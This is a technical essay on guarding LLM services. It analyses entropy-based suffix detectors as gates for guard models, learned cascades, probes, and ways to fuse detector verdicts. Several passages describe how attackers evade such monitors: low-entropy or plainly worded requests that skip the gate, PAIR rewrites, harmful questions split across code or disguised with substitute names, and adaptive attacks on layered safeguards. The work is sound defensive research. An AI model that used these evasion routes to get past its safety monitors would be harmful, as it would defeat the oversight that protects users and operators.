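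The gate saves processor time if $c_1$ is less than $(1 - e)\,c_2$, the guard time it avoids. If the guard takes 0.55 seconds, as the first version of Llama Guard did, and the gate skips 42% of prompts, the first stage can use up to 0.23 seconds of processor time per prompt before it cancels the savings. Computing entropy inside the serving engine should take far less than that. With a guard that takes 0.1 seconds, though, the limit drops to 0.04 seconds, and an operator who gives up prefix caching to get the entropies could easily exceed it.

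The escalation rate also changes with the traffic. If many users paste in long documents, prompt scores rise and the detector calls the guard more often. An operator who buys only enough guard capacity for the average rate must then either delay answers or let some prompts through unchecked.

### Less computation, sometimes a longer wait

A gate saves computation but can make users wait longer. The entropy score is complete only when the main model has processed the whole prompt, so a gated guard can't start until then. A guard that checks every prompt can start immediately and run alongside the main model.

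For example, suppose the main model needs 0.2 seconds to process the prompt, the guard needs 0.55 seconds, and the operator holds back the answer until the guard has finished. If the guard runs on every prompt in parallel with the main model, every user waits 0.55 seconds. If a gate skips the guard for 42% of prompts, those users wait 0.2 seconds and the other 58% wait 0.2 + 0.55 = 0.75 seconds. The average wait falls slightly, to 0.52 seconds, but most users wait longer. If the guard takes less time than the main model needs to process the prompt, running it in parallel adds no delay, and a gate can only add some.

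Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, measured a similar effect in GuardChain, a three-stage filter in which most prompts never reach the last and most expensive classifier. On familiar traffic, the whole chain took 32.8 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 24.3 for the last classifier alone. The chain was still cheaper because its early stages run on CPUs, which cost less per hour than GPUs.

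A gate is therefore most useful when computation is the bottleneck. Making 42% fewer guard calls may matter a great deal to a company that runs a 7-billion-parameter guard on millions of prompts a day, but one with spare graphics processors and impatient users may prefer to run the guard on every prompt.

### The test on 17,297 prompts

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the gate on their stream of 724 suffix attacks and 16,573 harmless prompts, with both versions of Llama Guard. At the threshold with the highest F1, the gate avoided 22.3% of the calls to the first version and 16.7% of the calls to the second. They then took all thresholds whose F1 rounds to the same top value and picked the one that avoided the most calls. This raised the share of calls avoided to 42.2% for the first version and 33.8% for the second.

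The table shows the results at these more generous thresholds. For comparison, it includes a windowed-perplexity gate with a threshold chosen the same way.

| Guard | Gate | Calls avoided | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | None | 0% | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Llama Guard 1 | Windowed perplexity | 18.2% | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Llama Guard 1 | CPD Online | 42.2% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
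| Llama Guard 2 | None | 0% | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Windowed perplexity | 13.5% | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Llama Guard 2 | CPD Online | 33.8% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

CPD Online avoided more than twice as many calls as windowed perplexity. Perplexity over the whole prompt was useless as a gate, avoiding only 8 calls in the entire stream with the first guard and 27 with the second. But the comparison favours CPD Online, because the stream's harmless prompts have about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks. The perplexity gates might do better on ordinary traffic.

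The gate has a drawback that is visible in the counts but not in F1. The next table gives the counts for Llama Guard 1 at 42.2% savings. The number of calls comes from the paper, and the rest was calculated from the rounded precision, recall and running time.

| | Guard on every prompt | Guard behind the gate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard calls | 17,297 | 9,996 | −7,301 |
| Guard time, GPU-hours | 2.6 | 1.5 | −1.1 |
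| Attacks caught | 615 | 594 | −21 |
| Attacks missed | 109 | 130 | +21 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 184 | 139 | −45 |

The gate saved about 1.1 hours on one graphics processor and reduced the number of harmless prompts wrongly blocked by about 45, but the system missed about 21 more attacks. Because the paper rounds recall to two decimals, the true number of additional missed attacks could be from 14 to 29. With Llama Guard 2, the same calculation gives 5,852 fewer calls, about 14 more missed attacks and about 3 fewer false blocks.

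Whether the gate is worth using depends on how harmful a missed attack is. At an assumed $3 an hour for the graphics processor, the gate saved about $3.35, or 16 cents for each additional attack that got through. Few operators would accept that saving in exchange for missing attacks that could produce dangerous answers. Avoiding 45 false blocks also has some value, but an operator can reduce false blocks with a better guard or a stricter cut-off while still checking every prompt.

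The gate fires on more than half of harmless prompts. Of the 9,996 prompts it sent to the guard, at most 724 were attacks, so at least 9,272 were harmless, or 56% of all the harmless prompts in the stream. A signal this common among harmless prompts is almost no evidence of an attack, so it justifies only a call to the guard.

These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the thresholds on the same stream they used to report the savings. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, measured the effect of this kind of choice in a related setting, where a router picks which of several models answers a request. Choosing the best single model on the test data made its rate of harmful answers look 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points lower when they split the prompts at random, and 4.5 to 11.3 points lower when the test prompts came from categories of harm absent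 from the training data. A gate threshold could mislead in the same way once attackers switch to a new method.

### Setting the gate threshold by recall

Putting a gate in front of a guard can only lower recall, since the system flags a prompt only if both stages flag it. According to *Agentic Security* (2026), if the two stages' errors are independent, the combined recall is the product of their recalls, and the combined false positive rate is the product of their false positive rates.

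The stream only partly fits this. The gate sent 56% of harmless prompts to the guard, so if the gate's and guard's errors were independent, about 103 of the guard's 184 false alarms would have remained, but about 139 did. The harmless prompts that Llama Guard wrongly flags evidently tend to have higher entropy scores than other harmless prompts, so a gate removes fewer false alarms than the product rule predicts.

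The product rule also shows why the gate and the alarm need different thresholds. CPD Online's alarm threshold caught 84% of attacks and flagged 18% of harmless prompts selected in the same way as those in the stream. As a gate, this threshold would avoid about 79% of guard calls. But if the detector and the guard make independent errors on attacks, the system would catch only 84% of the 615 attacks that the guard catches by itself, or 517. Missed attacks would rise from 109 to 207.

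This loss would lower F1 only slightly, from 0.81 to somewhere between 0.75 and 0.81, depending on how many of the guard's false alarms remained. F1 weights missed attacks and false alarms equally, so a drop in false alarms can offset a large drop in recall. F1 also ignores correctly allowed prompts, which are where a gate saves money, so two gates can have the same F1 and very different savings.

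*ScopeJudge* (2026), which tests monitors for AI agents that do security work, makes the same point about the unequal harm from misses and false alarms. In that setting, a miss lets an agent carry out a forbidden action, whereas a false alarm sends a legitimate action to a human for approval. The paper recommends two settings instead of the one with the best F1. One keeps recall high at low cost, and the other raises recall as far as it can before precision collapses. The case for putting recall first is even stronger for a gate, because its false alarms go to another model rather than a person.

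A floor on recall is a better way to choose the threshold:

1. Collect attacks of every kind that the guard should stop, run the guard on all of them and keep the ones it catches.
2. Compute the entropy scores of these attacks. For each kind of attack, find the highest threshold at which the gate still sends the required share to the guard, such as 99%.
3. Use the lowest of these thresholds.
4. Measure the escalation rate on real traffic at that threshold. If the savings are too small to matter, leave out the gate.

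The required share in step 2 counts only attacks that the guard catches, because skipping an attack the guard would have missed does no harm. In the test, the gate passed 594 of 615 such attacks to the guard, or about 97%. An operator who wanted 99% would have to lower the threshold and skip fewer guard calls. The paper doesn't report how many fewer.

Verifying a high floor takes many test attacks. To be 95% confident that the gate skips no more than 1% of attacks of a given kind, an operator needs to test about 300 of them without a single skip. With no skips in 50 attacks, the true skip rate could still be as high as 6%. One reason to test each kind of attack separately is that a large set of easy attacks can hide a kind that the gate often skips.

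*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a more formal version of this approach. Its monitor also uses a single threshold on a running signal, chosen to provably control the monitor's risks. The paper lists escalation to a stronger verifier as one response to an alarm. Such a guarantee holds only while new prompts resemble the calibration prompts, and an attacker tries to write prompts that differ from them.

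### Harmful requests without a suffix

The main objection to an entropy gate is that it can let harmful requests without a suffix skip the guard. Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe that the entropies of such requests are much like those of harmless ones, so both should skip the guard about equally often. The stream contained no such requests, but it allows a rough estimate of the effect. About 44% of harmless prompts skipped the guard. If the stream had also contained 300 plainly worded harmful requests, about 132 of them would have skipped it too. If the guard catches 85% of such requests, as it did with the suffix attacks, it would have caught about 112 of those 132. Over all 1,024 harmful prompts, the guard alone would have caught 870 (85%), compared with 737 (72%) with the gate.

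A gate that skips the guard for 44% of harmless prompts also misses about 44% of the plainly worded harmful requests that the guard would have caught. Better tuning doesn't help, because the entropy score can't distinguish these requests from harmless prompts. If an operator requires 99% recall on these requests, the gate has to send about 99% of harmless prompts to the guard, which eliminates nearly all the savings.

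The estimate that 132 requests would skip the guard may be too low. Plainly worded requests are often short, which gives a running sum few tokens over which to grow. Under the random-walk assumptions used earlier for long prompts, with no slack, a gate that sends 56% of 100-token prompts to the guard would send about 98% of 400-token prompts but only 6% of 25-token prompts. If the 300 requests were each 25 tokens long, about 280 would skip the guard. Slack and separate thresholds for different lengths would even out these rates, but they would not make the score better at recognising harm.

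A gate also lets an attacker avoid the guard by keeping the entropy score low, which leaves only the main model's refusal to overcome. If the guard checked every prompt, the attacker would have to get past it whatever the score. Bhatti and Vaddina include this kind of attacker in their threat model, citing earlier work in which adding text to the start of a query changed a router's decision.

### Catching what the gate skips

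One reply to the objection is that the main model already refuses plainly worded harmful requests, which is why attackers add suffixes. On this view, the guard is there for prompts that get past the model's refusals, and the stream tests the right ones.

This is a fair defence against the crudest requests, but many prompts without a suffix also get past a model's refusals. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested PAIR, a method in which one language model rewrites a harmful request in readable prose until another answers it. PAIR succeeded for 16% of harmful requests on Llama 3.1 8B, 25% on Llama-2-7B and 94% on Mistral 7B. Llama Guard flagged 67%, 75% and 87% of the corresponding prompts. The guard was therefore useful against a kind of attack that an entropy gate might skip. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested only suffixes, so it is unknown whether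 a gate would skip these prompts.

The main model's refusals also follow its developer's policy, which may not match the operator's. For example, a bank may want its assistant to refuse requests for investment tips that the model would otherwise answer. The operator can put such a rule in the guard's policy, but the rule has no effect on prompts that aren't sent to the guard.

A more direct remedy is to add a semantic screen that takes little compute, and to call the guard if either the entropy score or the screen's score reaches its threshold. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes such a screen, which uses embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) to detect harmful and jailbreak-style prompts before they reach the main model. Detection patterns differed between families of attack, which the paper gives as a reason to adapt the threshold instead of fixing one for all of them.

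A good screen could catch most of the harmful requests that skip the guard while adding few guard calls. Suppose it flags 90% of plainly worded harmful requests and 5% of harmless prompts, independently of the entropy score. Of the 132 harmful requests that skipped the guard, only about 13 would still skip it, and the share of calls avoided would fall only from 42% to about 40%. These rates are invented, however, and a screen that does this well on familiar prompts may do much worse on new ones, as GuardChain did.

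An operator could also call the guard on every prompt about a sensitive topic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes such a filter at OpenAI, where a fast classifier determines whether content relates to biology and, if it does, triggers a check that takes more compute. Recognising a topic is easier than judging intent, and the filter treats a student's question and an attacker's alike, so it doesn't depend on the attacker sounding malicious.

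Topic filters work best when the operator worries about a few well-defined dangers. They are less useful against general abuse, because almost any topic can be part of a scam or a threat. The request for a message to trick a grandmother out of her bank password is about family and banking, and few operators would send every prompt on those subjects to the guard. Attackers can also disguise the topic. Cunningham and colleagues report attacks that spread a harmful question across harmless-looking pieces of code or replace chemical names with those of food flavourings.

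The most complete remedy is to call the guard on every prompt and use the entropy score only to decide when to call a stronger check, such as a larger reasoning model. The average compute per prompt becomes $c_2 + e' c_3$, where $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the compute used by the guard and the stronger check, and $e'$ is the share of prompts that reach the stronger check. The guard then checks the meaning of every prompt, and it can run in parallel with the main model.

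The entropy threshold has to be much higher in this design. At the alarm threshold described above, 18% of harmless prompts would go to the stronger check. If that check costs ten times as much as the guard, the average cost per prompt would be about 2.8 times that of the guard alone. Sending only 2% of prompts would reduce this to 1.2 times. A higher threshold misses more suffixes, but the guard has already checked those prompts, so a miss does less damage than it would if the detector decided which prompts reached the guard.

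*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tests a related design on legal contracts that contain hidden instructions for the model reviewing them. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, checks every contract, and a much larger model re-examines the ones that Haiku flags. The second check reduced the false positive rate to 0.00% without lowering recall. Because Haiku flagged few contracts, the second check added only 0.02 cents per document to the cost of Haiku alone. The two models together matched the precision of Claude Opus, Anthropic's larger model, at less than a sixth of the cost.

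In that design, the larger model reviews only what the smaller one flags, so it removes false alarms but can't recover attacks that the smaller model misses. An entropy alarm could help with those misses by sending a prompt to the larger model even when the smaller one has labelled it safe. The evidence from contracts supports checking everything with a small model, but it doesn't show how well entropy would select prompts for the larger one.

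For a general chat service, the safest choice is to run the guard on every prompt, and guards with 3 or 4 billion parameters make this cheaper than it was with the 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard in the test. If that is still too expensive, the operator should add a semantic screen to the entropy gate. An entropy gate by itself makes sense only if the guard's sole job is to catch suffix attacks and other safeguards handle the rest.

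### Learned first stages

Several companies and research groups have built gates that learn from examples of harmful prompts instead of using a statistical signal. Their results show how much a cascade can save when its first stage responds to a prompt's meaning, and how such a cascade can fail.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers protect its Claude models against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version had separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the prompt and answer together as the model writes the answer, to catch requests that attackers had split up or disguised. This improved protection but required 50% more computation.

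They then put a smaller classifier in front, about a third of the size and cost of the main one. They set its threshold by recall, so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks collected from red-teamers, the people they paid to try to break the system. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The first stage still accounted for 77% of the total cost because it cost a third of a unit on every exchange, while the second stage cost one unit on only that 10%.

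In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the main model's internal activations. Like the entropy detector, it reuses computation the main model already performs. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the system averages the two stages' scores instead of using the second stage's score alone.

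| System | Escalated | Computation relative to the earlier version | Refusals on real traffic | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | No gate | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | No gate | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | About 10% | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then classifier | About 5.5% | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

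Moving from the exchange classifier to the two-stage system cut computation by a factor of 5.4, but the gate was responsible for only part of that reduction. The updated second-stage classifier accounted for a factor of 3 by itself, and the cascade and other changes contributed the remaining factor of about 1.8. The final version's reduction is easier to credit to its design, because it replaced the small classifier, which had used most of the computation, with a probe that adds almost none.

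Red-teamers found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the two-stage system and one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries to the final version. These are too few to say that the final version is safer, but they do suggest that the gate caused no obvious loss of protection. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the entropy gate, because people spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the whole final system.

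However, the classifiers look for only a few kinds of weapons information, which are rare in ordinary traffic, and Anthropic had a large collection of attacks for training and calibration. An operator who wants to block every kind of harmful request would have to escalate more prompts and would have less data on each kind.

GuardChain, a system by Majhi and colleagues, first applies a list of text patterns, then a LightGBM classifier that relies mainly on word and character frequencies, and finally a small neural network that runs on a graphics processor. LightGBM gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1. GuardChain treats scores between 0.35 and 0.65 as uncertain and sends only those prompts to the neural network. It accepts LightGBM's verdict on the rest.

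On test prompts from the same sources as the training data, LightGBM decided 80% of cases and only 1.9% reached the neural network. But the chain's F1 was 0.91, lower than LightGBM alone (0.97) or the neural network alone (0.96). Adding the text patterns to LightGBM had already lowered F1 to 0.91, and too few prompts reached the neural network for it to raise F1 much.

The results were much worse on prompts from five sources that Majhi and colleagues had left out of training. LightGBM confidently labelled 72.2% of the attacks harmless, so they never reached the neural network. The chain's F1 was 0.573, compared with 0.981 for the neural network alone. The network's F1 overstates how well it did, because 97% of the test prompts were attacks and flagging every prompt would have scored 0.985. Still, the network caught 97.5% of the attacks.

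The omitted sources, including AdvBench and HarmBench, consist largely of plainly worded harmful requests, while the training data contained many prompts built from jailbreak templates. LightGBM apparently learned to recognise the style of jailbreaks. The entropy gate has much the same weakness, although its score comes from a formula rather than training.

Widening the escalation margin from 0.05 to 0.15 on either side of the midpoint helped only a little, raising F1 on the unfamiliar prompts from 0.478 to 0.573. A rule that escalates only uncertain cases misses prompts on which the first stage is confidently wrong. Similarly, an operator should not treat an entropy score well below the gate threshold as confidence that the request is harmless, because the score means only that the text is statistically ordinary.

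Google DeepMind's cascade for Gemini also escalates uncertain cases, but its first stage is a probe. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use it to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The system allows a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and asks a language model about the cases in between:

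$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & s(x) \leq \tau_1 \\ \text{language model's verdict} & \tau_1 < s(x) < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & s(x) \geq \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. When the probe sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, the error was lower than with either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues warn that the error bars are wide. Their error measure also weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so it favours systems that raise few false alarms.

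The upper threshold saves more calls because the system can flag obvious attacks without calling the guard. But an entropy detector raises so many false alarms that an upper threshold is safe only if it is very high.

The probe's design strongly affects how many attacks it misses. A basic probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, which takes the highest score over short stretches of text, missed 3%. On a set of known jailbreaks, which included appended suffixes, the basic probe missed 70% and the selected one 2.4%. But the selected probe still missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

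For an operator who runs the main model, a probe is the obvious alternative to an entropy gate. Anyone who can modify the serving engine to return entropies can probably also extract the activations a probe uses. The probe needs labelled examples and must be retrained for each model, but it can flag plainly worded harmful requests.

If a good probe also catches most suffixes, the entropy score may add little. None of these studies tested the two together. An operator could check by recording both scores for a set of attacks and counting those the guard catches that the entropy score would have escalated but the probe would not.

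## When the two detectors disagree

When an operator runs both detectors on every prompt, the entropy detector marks each prompt as alarm or quiet, and the guard marks it as safe or unsafe. Each of the four combinations has more than one possible cause.

| Entropy detector | Guard | Usual cause | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Unsafe | A harmful request with an adversarial suffix | Odd but harmless text on a sensitive subject, such as a log from a hacked server |
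| Quiet | Unsafe | A plainly worded harmful request or a handwritten jailbreak | A harmless question that the guard misjudges, such as a nurse asking about lethal doses; a suffix that barely raises entropy |
| Alarm | Safe | A log, code, text in a rare language or a very long document | A suffix that misleads the guard |
| Quiet | Safe | An ordinary prompt | An attack that gets past both detectors |

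### The combination that a gate hides

The gate that Alshaalan and Rodrigues propose can hide one of these combinations, the quiet but unsafe prompt. If the operator sets the gate threshold as high as the alarm threshold, the guard never runs on a quiet prompt, so the system records the plainly worded harmful requests as harmless.

This also distorts the operator's logs. The only disagreements they contain are cases where the entropy detector flagged a prompt and the guard labelled it safe, and most of those flags are false alarms. Someone reading the logs would conclude that the guard is mainly useful for correcting an oversensitive entropy detector.

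A lower gate threshold reveals the hidden cases with scores between the two thresholds. To estimate how many others there are, the operator can run the guard on a random sample of the prompts the gate skips. With the error rates in the worked example below, the guard would label about 18 of every 1,000 quiet prompts unsafe, so even a small sample would show that hidden cases exist.

### Disagreements in which both detectors are right

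The entropy detector and the guard model check for different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong. Both are right if the entropy detector passes the request about the grandmother's bank password and the guard labels it unsafe, or if the entropy detector flags a pasted server log and the guard labels it safe.

The two verdicts conflict only when they can't both be true of the same prompt. A harmful request with a suffix should set off both detectors, so if only one flags it, the other has made a mistake.

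If the guard labels a prompt unsafe but the entropy detector doesn't flag it, the label still stands, because many harmful requests have no suffix. An alarm on a prompt the guard labels safe is harder to interpret, and the operator needs to know which text triggered it. A pasted log would account for the alarm, but a paragraph with no clear purpose after a short request could be a suffix that has also misled the guard.

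### Calculating the chance of an attack

Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the standard rule for combining yes-or-no verdicts from several detectors. They were working on surveillance systems in which each sensor reports only its decision. For two detectors, the rule starts with the odds of an attack before either verdict is known and multiplies them by one likelihood ratio for each verdict:

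$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid e, g)}{P(\text{harmless} \mid e, g)} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{P(e \mid \text{attack})}{P(e \mid \text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(g \mid \text{attack})}{P(g \mid \text{harmless})}$$

Here $b$ is the base rate, $e$ is the entropy detector's verdict and $g$ is the guard's. Odds of $o$ correspond to a probability of $o/(1+o)$. Engineers often take logarithms, which turns the product into a weighted sum that gives more reliable detectors larger weights. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) gives the rule in this logarithmic form.

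For the entropy detector, the example uses the recall of 0.84 and false positive rate of 0.18 from the test with high-perplexity harmless prompts. For the guard, it uses the first version of Llama Guard, with a recall of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.011. The likelihood ratios are then:

- alarm: 0.84 / 0.18 = 4.7
- quiet: 0.16 / 0.82 = 0.20
- unsafe: 0.85 / 0.011 = 77
- safe: 0.15 / 0.989 = 0.15

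If 4.2% of prompts are attacks, the prior odds of an attack are 0.042 / 0.958, or 0.044. When there is both an alarm and an unsafe label, the odds rise to 0.044 × 4.7 × 77, or about 16, which is a probability of 94%. The table shows all four combinations of detector results and the expected number of prompts for each among 10,000. The last column repeats the calculation for a service where one prompt in 1,000 is an attack.

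| Verdicts | Attacks | Harmless prompts | Chance of an attack | Chance with one attack in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, unsafe | 300 | 19 | 94% | 27% |
| Quiet, unsafe | 57 | 86 | 40% | 1.5% |
| Alarm, safe | 53 | 1,705 | 3% | 0.07% |
| Quiet, safe | 10 | 7,769 | 0.1% | 0.003% |

The detectors disagree on about 1,900 of the 10,000 prompts, and 110 of those are attacks. If only the guard model flags a prompt, that is a strong warning. If only the entropy detector flags it, that is usually a false alarm, because the entropy detector raises so many of them.

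The last column shows how much the base rate matters. When attacks are rare, almost three quarters of the prompts that both detectors flag are harmless. Operators seldom know the base rate well. *Active Authentication on Mobile Devices* (2015), which applies the rule to checking whether the owner is still using a phone, notes that prior probabilities are not available in practice and sets the threshold by a target error rate instead.

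The same approach works here, because the base rate changes the probabilities but not the order of the four combinations. An operator can start by flagging the most suspicious combination and go down the table, stopping before the next row would push the false positive rate above the acceptable limit. Flagging only the first row gives a rate of 0.2%. Adding the second raises it to 1.1%, and adding the third to 19%.

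### What the calculation leaves out

The 40% figure assumes that every attack carries a suffix. Suppose instead that the same 420 harmful prompts are 20 suffix attacks and 400 plainly worded requests, that the guard catches 85% of both kinds, and that the entropy detector flags the plain requests as often as it flags harmless prompts. The chance that a prompt flagged only by the guard is harmful then rises from 40% to about 77%, the same as the guard's precision on its own, because the entropy detector's verdict carries almost no information about plain requests. For a prompt that both detectors flag, the chance falls from 94% to 80%. This second mix is probably closer to ordinary traffic, so an operator shouldn't discount the guard's warning just because the entropy detector didn't flag the prompt.

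The guard's recall can also fall, because some attackers tune their prompts against the guard as well as the main model. If the guard catches only 20% of attacks, the chance that a prompt is an attack when the entropy detector flags it and the guard labels it safe rises from 3% to about 14%. The operator might not notice this from the traffic, because the share of prompts with this combination of verdicts would rise only from about 17.6% to 19.9%, and a few more users pasting in code could cause the same increase.

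Finally, the rule requires the recall and false positive rate of each detector. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* estimates these without labelled examples by comparing each detector with the combined verdict of all the others. With only two detectors, each would be compared only with the other, and every plain request that the guard correctly flagged would count as a miss for the entropy detector. An operator with two detectors therefore needs prompts that people have labelled.

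### Where independence fails

The rule is optimal only if the two verdicts are conditionally independent (*Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, 2026). This means that when one detector misses an attack, the other is no more likely than usual to miss it too, and when one flags a harmless prompt, the other is no more likely than usual to flag it.

The two detectors' errors aren't quite independent on harmless prompts. In the gating test, more of Llama Guard's false alarms remained after gating than would have if the errors were independent. The counts imply a correlation of about 0.04, which is small but matters because the guard's false alarms are so rare. If the same correlation held at the alarm threshold, both detectors would flag about 34 in 10,000 harmless prompts instead of 19. The chance that a prompt flagged by both is an attack would fall from 94% to 90%, or from 27% to 17% if one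 prompt in 1,000 is an attack.

Correlated misses are more dangerous. Suppose the entropy detector misses a share $m_e$ of attacks, the guard misses a share $m_g$, and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$. The share of attacks that both miss is then

$$m_e m_g + \rho \, s_e s_g, \qquad \text{where } s = \sqrt{m(1 - m)} \text{ for each detector}$$

The two detectors have miss rates of 0.16 and 0.15. If their errors are independent, 2.4% of attacks get past both, but a correlation of 0.3 raises that to 6.3%. Some correlation is likely, since a short or unusually smooth suffix might evade both.

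*Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends Chair and Varshney's rule to correlated detectors. With only two detectors, the operator can more simply count how many attacks and how many harmless prompts in a labelled set fall into each of the four combinations of verdicts. Dividing the share of all attacks that fall into a combination by the share of all harmless prompts that do gives the likelihood ratio for that pair of verdicts, which already accounts for any correlation. This method needs many examples. If only 0.2% of harmless prompts set off both detectors, 10,000 harmless prompts will provide about 20 such cases.

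### A test of seven layered safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how much the failures of different safeguards overlap. They protected Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training, with seven safeguards: a windowed likelihood filter, a statistic for detecting unusual tokens, an 8-billion-parameter guard, two probes, a system prompt that encourages refusals, and a method that queries the model with several slightly altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the answers. An automated search then tried to get 100 harmful requests past each safeguard, using fluent text and adapting to that safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran each search three times and later repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B.

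They distinguish three measurements. The first is whether the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when the attacker adapts to each one separately. The second, which the formula above describes, is whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt. The third is how often an attacker succeeds against all the safeguards together.

In the first measurement, the correlations between pairs of safeguards other than the guard ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Much of this overlap arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. Even with no safeguards, two runs of the same attack on the model had a correlation of 0.62. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for these differences between requests, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171. They found no evidence that any particular pair of safeguards shares a weakness, but they don't claim that the safeguards are independent.

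The second measurement used 800 attack prompts. The guard blocked 786 of them and the likelihood filter blocked none. But when the attack was a single fixed suffix, the filter blocked all 100 prompts. So a statistical detector can be excellent against one kind of attack, yet catch nothing that the guard misses in another. The likelihood filter is the safeguard most like an entropy detector, but Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't test CPD Online. They also put the fluent text before the request instead of after it, so the result doesn't show how CPD Online would handle fluent suffixes.

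In the third measurement, the safeguards did worse together than their separate results suggested. With six safeguards and no guard model, 47% of attempts involved requests that had got past every safeguard separately, but 57% of attacks on the combined system succeeded. None of the four tested pairs let through fewer attacks than its better member did alone. If an operator multiplies two miss rates and gets 2.4%, that figure is therefore better treated as a best case once attackers can adapt to the whole system.

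The guard's own result also depended on the attack. With the guard alone, the automated search succeeded in 3% of attempts. A second method, which used a language model to rewrite the request, succeeded in 19%, although it tried only about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. So recall measured against one attack method may be far too high for another, which would make every probability calculated from it wrong too.

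### Both must flag, either may flag, or follow the guard

The sensible rules for combining the two verdicts are to flag a prompt if both detectors flag it, if either one does, or if the guard does, whatever the entropy detector's verdict. The table applies these rules to the 420 suffix attacks and 9,580 harmless prompts in the example. The last column shows when each rule does the least total harm, depending on how many times worse a missed attack is than a false alarm.

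| Rule | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Best if a miss is worse by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must flag | 120 | 19 | Less than 1.5 |
| Follow the guard | 63 | 105 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Either may flag | 10 | 1,811 | More than 32 |

Following the guard is the best rule unless the operator cares very little or very much about missed attacks, because the entropy alarm is too weak to overrule a much more accurate detector. When attacks are rarer, requiring both to flag is best over a wider range. With one attack in 1,000, it beats following the guard until a miss is about 66 times as bad as a false alarm. These figures again assume that every attack has a suffix. Requiring both to flag would let through most plainly worded harmful requests, so it is a poor rule for a general chat service.

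Flagging a prompt whenever either detector does catches the most attacks, but it quickly produces too many false alarms to be usable. Alotaibi and Ahmed's complete system, which blocked a prompt if any of its seven safeguards did, refused 83% of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 8% for the unprotected model. Adding up the refusals caused by each safeguard alone gave a prediction of only 60%. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the way the model generates its answer, and these interacted to cause refusals that none had caused alone. Two detectors that only examine the prompt shouldn't interact in this way, but the entropy detector's false alarms would still make the rule impractical for blocking.

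### Combining scores

A yes-or-no verdict discards information, because a prompt that barely reaches the alarm threshold counts the same as one that scores ten times higher. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) showed that three or more sensors that report only decisions can together outperform the most reliable one. If the sensors also report how good their evidence is, the combined system performs about as well as one with access to all the raw data. A system with only two detectors therefore has good reason to combine scores instead of verdicts.

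Anthropic's system for Claude does this. When the probe escalates an exchange, Cunningham and colleagues combine its score with that of the external classifier:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Both scores are logits (log-odds). If the probe's score is 2.0 and the classifier's is −1.0, the combined score is 0.65, so a strongly positive probe score can outweigh a mildly negative classifier score.

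On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, combining the probe with an external classifier let through fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining two external classifiers brought only a modest improvement. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the difference to the probe's scores being less correlated with the external classifier's than the two external classifiers' scores were with each other. They chose the weights using the test data, which may exaggerate the benefit, but equal weights did almost as well.

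This is encouraging for other pairs of detectors that rely on different signals. However, the probe and the classifier had both learned to recognise the same kinds of harm. An entropy score measures something else, and it isn't on a log-odds scale, so the 0.55 and 0.45 weights can't carry over. An operator would have to fit new ones to labelled prompts, for instance by logistic regression:

$$z = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \, s(x) + \beta_2 \, g(x)$$

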